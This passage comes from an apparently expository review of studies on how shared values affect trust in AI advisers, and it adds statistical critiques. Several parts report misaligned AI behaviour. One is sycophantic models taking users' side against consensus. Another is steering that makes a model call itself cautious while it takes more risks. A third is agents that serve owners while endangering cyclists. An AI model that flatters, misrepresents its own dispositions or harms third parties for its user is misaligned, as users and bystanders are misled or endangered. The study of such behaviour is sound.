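The advice experiments described so far gave each participant one AI. In *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, Li and Xu (2025) offered participants two advisers with different values and asked whose advice they would want in imagined dilemmas about finance, healthcare and human resources. Both advisers were AIs for half of the participants and humans for the other half. Li and Xu ran two experiments, with 145 and 116 participants aged 18 to 28.

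The experiment with 145 people measured perceived similarity by having participants read statements about social issues from a conservative adviser and an open-minded one, then say which was more like them. In the other experiment, participants filled in Schwartz's questionnaire and saw radar charts of their own ten values overlaid with those of each adviser. The researchers controlled the match by giving only one adviser a profile close to the participant's.

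Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how willing they were to consult each adviser. They also chose whose advice they would adopt and rated their certainty from 1 to 4. This certainty rating was counted as positive if they chose the more similar adviser and negative if they chose the other, so an average above zero means that people preferred the similar adviser.

| Size of the preference (*d*) | AI advisers | Human advisers |
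|---|---|---|
| Statements: whom to consult | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Statements: whose advice to adopt | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Charts: whom to consult | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Charts: whose advice to adopt | 1.63 | 1.60 |

Here *d* is the average preference divided by the standard deviation of participants' preferences. If those preferences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.79 means that about 79% of people leaned towards the similar adviser, and a *d* of 1.63 means that about 95% did. These preferences are much more consistent than one might expect from the modest differences in the cruise control follow-up or the investment game.

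The design largely explains why. Each participant saw the two advisers side by side and knew almost nothing about them except how well their values matched the participant's own, so even a weak preference could settle the choice. The results show that people prefer the similar adviser when all else is equal, but not how much accuracy they would give up to get one. Measuring that would require advisers that differed in both accuracy and values. Li and Xu measured what people said they would do, so these figures are not comparable with the rates of switching in the judge–advisor experiments.

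The rules for excluding participants could also have inflated the results. The researchers removed anyone who gave contradictory answers about which adviser was more similar to them, and in the chart experiment they also removed anyone who chose the wrong adviser as more similar. People who misread the chart have no reason to prefer the adviser who really matches them, so removing them raises the average. The average then covers only people who recognised the matching adviser, rather than everyone who was offered one.

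The exclusions hardly matter, because they affected only 2 of 147 people in the experiment with statements and 4 of 120 in the one with charts. Even if all four had been in the AI group and had no preference, the largest effect for AI would fall only from 1.63 to about 1.46. The same rule would have excluded many people from the hostage experiment, where participants on average rated the wrong agents as most similar. Values are evidently much easier to read from a chart of ten than to infer from advice about a raid, although few real AI systems come with such a chart.

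The chart experiment included both factual and value questions about each subject. In an invented example from medicine, a factual question might be which of two drugs is more likely to cure a patient, and a value question might be whether a longer life is worth more pain. The preference for the similar adviser was not noticeably weaker on factual questions, although an adviser's regard for tradition has no obvious bearing on which drug works. This result, like Twyman and colleagues' result with human advisers, is hard to reconcile with the salient value similarity model.

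### Whether an AI's values matter less than a person's

On value questions, participants preferred the similar adviser less strongly when the advisers were AIs than when they were human (*p* = 0.012 for whom to consult and 0.015 for whose advice to adopt). The difference was not significant on factual questions. Li and Xu suggest that people usually treat an AI much as they would treat a person, but that a question about values prompts them to reflect that an AI has no real values of its own.

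The evidence that the type of question changes the gap between AI and human advisers is stronger for whose advice people adopt than for whom they consult. The adoption data were about seven times as likely if the type of question changed the gap as if it did not. The consultation data were about equally likely either way, so they provide almost no evidence for or against a difference.

Li and Xu think this result shows that people are less vigilant about whether an AI's values match their own than about whether a person's do, and they warn that this is dangerous in high-stakes decisions. But their scores record only the difference between the ratings of two advisers, which can also be small when people don't want moral advice from any AI. Suppose someone rates her willingness to consult two human advisers at 8 and 4, and two AIs at 3 and 2. She prefers the similar adviser by 4 points among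 humans and 1 point among AIs, but the smaller gap reflects her reluctance to consult either AI rather than carelessness about their values. The average rating of each adviser would distinguish this reluctance from a lack of vigilance.

Other research gives some reason to suspect that people are reluctant to take advice from AI. Shryock (*People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*) reports on work led by the University of Kent in which people facing ethical dilemmas consistently preferred human advisers to AI ones, even when both gave the same advice.

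People who are reluctant to take an AI's advice may still be influenced by it. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff gave participants advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice from an AI influenced their choices about as much as advice from a human. The recommendation itself mattered more than the kind of adviser. Advice to follow a moral rule reliably led more people to do so, while advice to choose the greater good had little effect. If an experiment gave each participant only one kind of advice, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the recommendation for a difference between advisers.

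### Chatbots with opinions

Language models let researchers have an AI argue for a position in conversation instead of relying on written scenarios. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the UK chatted with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich, space exploration or the use of animals in research. The researchers asked for each participant's opinion beforehand, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal. They also told it to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

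Participants trusted the model more when it argued for the position they held. The correlation between supporting the proposal and trusting the model was 0.29 when the model argued for the proposal and −0.24 when it argued against it. This is better evidence than most of the moral dilemmas with cars provide, because opinion was almost evenly divided (456 in favour, 419 against and 124 neutral) and the effect appeared in both directions, so a general liking for one side cannot explain it. The effect was moderate, with a standardised regression coefficient of about 0.22 for shared opinion, or roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

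Sharing a personality had no such benefit. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, and both groups trusted the extroverted model about equally. Eder and colleagues suggest that an introvert may find it hard work to keep a conversation going with an equally reserved partner. Since not every similarity makes people trust an AI more, it is a little more likely that shared opinions and values matter in their own right.

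Participants also rated a model that agreed with them as more competent and more persuasive, but their opinions moved further after talking to one that disagreed. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that AI may be unusually good at changing the minds of people who disagree with it. They considered whether participants who already agreed had no room left to move on the opinion scale, but only 3% had reached the end of it.

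A statistical effect called regression to the mean may account for some of the result. Suppose a woman slightly favours higher taxes, with a true opinion of 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, but happens to answer 1 at first. If nothing changes her mind, her second answer will be about 0.5. This drop would count as half a point of persuasion if her model had argued against the taxes, and as half a point in the wrong direction if it had argued for them. Across many people, such errors make the opposing model look more persuasive than it is. A group that answered the questions twice without a conversation in between would show how large the problem is.

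This doesn't affect the finding that participants moved an average of 0.2 points towards whatever the model was arguing, since the researchers assigned its side at random. But it does mean that this experiment alone can't show that a disagreeable chatbot changes more minds. The researchers also deliberately chose low-stakes topics, and participants could talk to the model for five minutes without depending on it for anything.

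Whether an AI agrees with people seems to affect their opinion of it more than their decisions. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants judged news articles for bias with GPT's help. Their opinion of the AI depended on how well its assessment fitted their own views, but their political leanings had little effect on their decisions. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the article were more persuasive. Participants tended to go along with the explanations and became more confident even when the AI's label differed from the reference label.

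Political beliefs may matter more when the AI passes moral judgement. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) found that people's trust in such verdicts, and their willingness to act, depended partly on how well their political and moral beliefs fitted the setting in which the AI was used. General attitudes to AI also mattered, so someone may distrust a verdict without objecting to its values. Liu and Moore doubt that an AI could mediate effectively in morally complex situations.

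### Showing writers what an AI values

Gao and colleagues tested whether people rely less on an AI after seeing a description of its values. The experiment had 149 participants, 76 in the United States and 73 in India. Each wrote two short texts, such as a paragraph about a favourite food or a request to a boss for two weeks' leave, while GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. The task involved no risk, because writing badly had no consequences for participants, so the results provide some evidence about reliance but very little about trust.

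The researchers took the AI's values from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on social attitudes. One group saw these answers as bar charts before writing. Another answered the same questions before seeing the AI's answers, and a third saw the AI's answers beside their own. The remaining participants never saw the AI's values.

| Gao and colleagues' comparison | Share of text from the AI |
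|---|---|
| No values shown | 36% |
| AI's values shown, without the writer's own | 24% |

Reliance fell by an average of 20% across the three groups that saw the AI's values. Only the group in the table, whose members saw the AI's values without first considering their own, relied on the AI significantly less than the baseline group. The researchers had expected the direct comparison to reduce reliance the most, since it makes any mismatch obvious, but it reduced reliance no more than the other versions did.

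Even the significant result is fragile, because the 79 people in the table's two groups each wrote two texts and the test treats all 158 texts as independent. Someone who accepts many suggestions when writing about food probably also accepts many when asking for leave. If the correlation between a writer's two texts is above about 0.37, the result no longer meets the researchers' own threshold for significance.

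Everyone who saw the AI's values saw the same ones, so the experiment did not assign how similar they were to each participant's own. Among these participants, those whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text, mainly when they differed on social values, as one would expect if people rely more on an AI that shares their values. But the regression did not account for country, and Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI, compared with 18% for Americans. It therefore could not separate the effect of any difference in values between the two countries from other reasons Indian and American writers use AI differently. Most of the suggestions were also neutral with respect to the values in the charts, so writers had little to object to.

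## Whether trust won by similarity is well placed

An agent that gains a person's trust by sharing their values helps them only if it also deserves that trust. Most researchers who studied value similarity measured how much people trusted an agent but did not test whether that trust was justified.

### Appropriate trust

Trust is appropriate when it matches how trustworthy the agent is. Mehrotra's 2021 research plan begins with value similarity and ends with how to guide people to trust AI appropriately and how to verify that they do.

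*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) examined 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022 and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. Some researchers call trust appropriate when an agent's perceived performance matches its actual performance, and others do so when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The reviewers define it as a match between a person's belief about an agent's trustworthiness and its actual trustworthiness, so overestimating trustworthiness is over-trust and underestimating it is under-trust.

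They also distinguish appropriate trust, which matches the agent's trustworthiness, from warranted trust, which must be caused by that trustworthiness. Suppose a shopper trusts an online shop because its website looks polished, and the shop happens to be honest. Her trust is appropriate but not warranted, because she would have trusted a dishonest shop with the same website. Trust based on shared values could also match an agent's trustworthiness only by luck.

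Suppose people think an agent that shares their values is right 75% of the time and one that doesn't is right 60% of the time, regardless of the agents' actual accuracy (these figures are invented).

| | Agent is right 80% of the time | Agent is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the person's values | Estimate 75% (5 points too low) | Estimate 75% (25 points too high) |
| Does not share them | Estimate 60% (20 points too low) | Estimate 60% (10 points too high) |

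An experimenter who varies only similarity sees one column of this table. In both columns similarity raises trust by 15 points, which makes people's estimates more accurate for the good agent and less accurate for the bad one. If she knows the agent's accuracy and asks participants to estimate it, she can tell which of these happened, but not whether they would have noticed a worse agent. Most of the experiments on values don't allow even the first check, because there is no correct rating to compare with a 4 on a five-point trust scale.

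Varying both similarity and reliability fills all four cells, so comparing the columns within each row shows whether trust follows reliability. In the table it does not, since the estimates are the same in both columns. If they fell from 75% to 45% in the top row and from 60% to 30% in the bottom row, people would be telling good agents from bad ones equally well in both rows, and similarity would raise the estimates by 15 points in each column. If the top row fell only from 75% to 70%, similarity would be making people overlook errors.

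Twyman and colleagues varied both how closely human advisers shared participants' values and how good their advice was. They found that similarity raised trust by roughly the same amount whether the advice was good or bad. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested machines that resembled people in their mistakes rather than their values. There, similarity raised trust about twice as much when the advice was wrong, though the difficulty of the questions may explain that.

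Mehrotra and colleagues cite a similar argument by Miller that researchers can't tell whether they have improved people's calibration unless they vary how trustworthy the machine is. The review also covers several studies in which people found human-like systems more benevolent or trustworthy without becoming better at judging when to trust them. Similarly, in one experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

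### When similarity is part of being trustworthy

The table separates similarity from reliability. That is reasonable when the question is factual, such as whether a building contains gunpowder, but not when the right answer depends on what the person wants.

Two hypothetical medical AIs each judge the facts of a case correctly 90% of the time. In 60 out of 100 decisions between two treatments, the facts determine which is better for any patient. In the other 40, the answer depends on whether the patient cares more about living longer or living more comfortably. One AI has the same priority as the patient, and the other has the opposite one.

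The similar AI recommends the better treatment for her 90 times. The dissimilar one does so 54 times in the first group (90% of 60) and only 4 times in the second, when a mistake about the facts happens to lead it to the treatment she would prefer. That makes 58. In general, if a fraction *s* of decisions depends on preferences and each AI gets the facts right with probability *a*, the similar AI's advantage is

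*s* × (2*a* − 1),

which here is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. The patient is right to trust the similar AI more, and an experimenter who called this bias would be mistaken. She would even do slightly better with a similar AI that got the facts right only 60% of the time than with the dissimilar one.

How much extra trust similarity deserves therefore depends on the task. Twyman and colleagues' students were estimating death rates, so *s* was zero and an adviser's opinions about money should not have made them trust it more. A driver who prefers comfort to speed has a much better reason to trust a cruise control system with the same preference. The search missions fall in between, since good advice depended on both the scan and the student's priorities. However, students' performance did not noticeably improve when the robot adopted those priorities.

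Even where preferences matter, the agent need not share the person's values. An AI that asked the patient what she cared about and applied her answer would also serve her 90 times out of 100. It would still fit Mayer and colleagues' idea of integrity, which doesn't require shared principles. Mehrotra's plan lists as a separate question how trust changes when a person believes that an agent takes her values into account, whatever its own may be.

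### Explanations that express integrity

The Delft researchers' next experiment turned from shared values to integrity. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to estimate the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. In each round, participants picked one of four answers, then saw an AI's answer and its explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate better than them, and chose whether to submit its answer or their own. They gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and the three top scorers could win a €15 voucher. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 rounds.

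Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, assigned at random. The baseline gave the source of the data and the calorie total. The other three each opened by naming a principle:

- Honesty explanations spelled out how uncertain the AI was.
- Transparency explanations described how it had reached its answer.
- Fairness explanations pointed out possible bias, for instance that only people from Western countries had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry.

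The researchers counted trust as appropriate in a round if the participant submitted the answer of the party they thought was better at the task, and that party did at least as well as the other. In many rounds participants contradicted themselves, for example by ticking the box and then submitting their own answer.

| Share of rounds | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
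| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Over-trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Under-trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Contradiction, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Contradiction, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

Only the fairness explanations made appropriate trust, as the researchers defined it, significantly more common, but they hardly changed how well people chose. Participants submitted the better answer, or an equally good one, in every round classed as appropriate trust or as a contradiction with a good outcome. These rounds made up 74.5% of the total with the baseline and 77.0% with the fairness explanations. The share of rounds in which people acted on their stated belief rose much more, from about 59% to 73%.

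The honesty explanations instead softened the loss of trust after a mistake. Participants could adjust a trust meter from 0 to 100 after each round. In the researchers' regression, honesty explanations raised the reading by about 8 points when the AI had just been wrong, but only about 3 points when it had been right. Appropriate trust was hardly more common than with the baseline. One participant said the AI "mostly talks about being honest" and, judging by all the rounds, seemed to be honest.

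It's hard to know how much of this came from the principles themselves. The three integrity explanations were more than twice as long as the baseline and contained different information, so a participant may have responded to learning that the data were biased rather than to the AI's stated concern for fairness. Testing an explanation that states the concern without mentioning the bias would separate the two effects.

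### Stated values and the choices a model makes

A stated value is useful to a person only if the agent acts on it. The five chatbots in the hostage rescue and the value charts in Li and Xu's experiment showed participants only stated values. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, and several other teams have measured the gap between the two.

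In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven language models on 56 values from Schwartz's theory, which are more specific than his ten types. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For every value in every scenario, they asked each model whether it agreed with the value and, separately, asked it to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. In one case, a model disagreed with the value of social power at work in India but chose to make the decisions for its team and enforce its own deadlines.

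The models' statements and choices conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. The models agreed with most values and usually picked the matching action, and these easy cases keep the overall rate low. The researchers' main measure, an F1 score, focuses on disagreement. It is 1 if a model's stated disagreements predict its choices perfectly and would be about 0.3 for random answers. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.18 and GPT-4o-mini, the best of the seven, scored 0.56. GPT-4o-mini's score and the counts of mismatches together imply that when it rejected a value, it chose the action expressing that value roughly half the time.

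These models are now old, and choosing between two written actions is itself close to answering a questionnaire. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values with rankings inferred from their choices in moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation for one large Llama model was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, which removed its weakest preferences from the stated ranking. But when models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, many rarely chose a side, and the correlation often fell to around zero or below.

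Part of the apparent gap may therefore come from forcing a model to rank values when it has no settled ranking of them. This would still be a problem for someone choosing an agent by its value profile, because a complete ranking of ten values may describe priorities the agent doesn't have.

One obvious way to build an agent with a chosen profile is to write a ranking into the model's instructions. Mahajan and colleagues tried this with each model's own stated ranking, but it did not reliably align the model's choices with that ranking. The Claude models' choices moved further from their stated rankings.

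The evidence on risk is more direct, because researchers have looked at what happens inside the models. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four small open-weight models using activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Some patterns came from descriptions of personality, such as a person who seeks thrills. Others came from the models' own decisions in two gambling games, one about turning over cards and the other about pumping up a balloon. In both, a player who keeps going can earn a larger reward but risks losing.

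The researchers compared each pattern with random ones. Patterns built from personality descriptions changed how the models described themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their play in none of 40. Patterns built from decisions changed play in all 16 tests and only weakly affected self-description. When the researchers combined one pattern of each kind, pointing in opposite directions, the model's reported appetite for risk and its actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of combinations.

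At least in models of this size, then, a developer could make an agent describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks. A client who chose the agent for its caution could not tell this from its profile. Similarly, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports weak or absent links between models' self-reported self-regulation and their risk-taking, although people who score high on this trait usually take fewer risks.

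Watching an agent's decisions is a better guide to whether trust is well placed, and the participants who read about cars and kidney allocations could see those decisions. But decisions in one task may reveal little about another. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, patterns built from play in one game kept only about 7% of their effect in the other.

### Models that agree with their users

An agent can also seem to share a person's outlook because it approves of whatever she does. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI agrees with or flatters people excessively. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 language models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted against every writer, but the models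 took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of chat. The table shows how much sycophancy changed ratings on seven-point scales.

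| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, and were more willing to use it again. In the imagined conflicts, this extra trust was misplaced, because the sycophantic model's verdict contradicted the consensus. The live chats are weaker evidence of misplaced trust, because nobody heard the other side of the participants' own conflicts and some participants may have been in the right.

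A sycophantic adviser's approval carries no information. Suppose a woman is right in half of her arguments. A candid adviser supports her in 90% of the arguments where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. Its support raises the chance that she is right from 50% to 82% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2)). A sycophantic adviser supports her 90% of the time whether she is right or wrong, so its support leaves the chance at 50%. She may conclude that the sycophantic adviser has better judgement because it agrees with her more often.

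Cheng and colleagues varied whether the model endorsed people's behaviour, but a model can share someone's values and still disapprove of what they did. A friend who cares as much about loyalty as you do may be the first to tell you that you have let someone down. If an experimenter measures perceived similarity by asking whether an agent "thinks like you", a flatterer could easily score high and that friend low. Similarly, developers who train a model on users' immediate approval may teach it to flatter, and then mistake the resulting rise in trust for success.

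### When a user's values put someone else at risk

In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. An agent can do what its user wants and still harm people who never chose to rely on it.

A hypothetical driver accepts some danger to get places quickly, and her car is built to match her. It comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, where overtaking at once would save her 20 seconds. For every 100,000 such manoeuvres, one driver and 50 cyclists would be injured. A one-in-100,000 risk to herself is well within what she accepts every day, so a car that applies her attitude to her own risk would overtake. If the car counted the cyclist's injuries equally, the risk would be 51 times as large, and it might wait for a wider stretch of road.

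By the usual definition, the driver's trust in the first car is appropriate, because she expects it to serve her goals and it does. She might well trust the second car less, since it keeps making her late for reasons that have little to do with her own safety. In one of the self-driving car studies, people who imagined being the passenger trusted a car more when it protected them instead of a pedestrian. A manufacturer that tuned its cars to maximise owners' trust could therefore make the roads more dangerous for everyone else, and its customer surveys would not reveal the problem because they don't cover other road users, such as cyclists.

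The driver need not be callous for this to happen. She may be willing to risk her own safety but not a stranger's, in which case the car has matched her attitude to one kind of risk and misapplied it to another. This mistake is easy to make when the reward weights have a single number for safety. Separate weights for her own safety and other people's would fix it for a considerate driver, but if she cared little about other people, a perfect match would reproduce her indifference and the cyclist would be no safer.

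Matching the car's values to those of people at large raises a different problem, because people disagree. Some of Yokoi and Nakayachi's students wanted a car to save five pedestrians at the cost of one and others did not, so no single car can share the values of both groups. But a car can follow a rule that both groups find acceptable, such as always leaving at least a fixed amount of room when overtaking a cyclist. Following such a rule is closer to what Mayer and colleagues mean by integrity than to similarity, and it gives the cyclist a reason to trust the car too.
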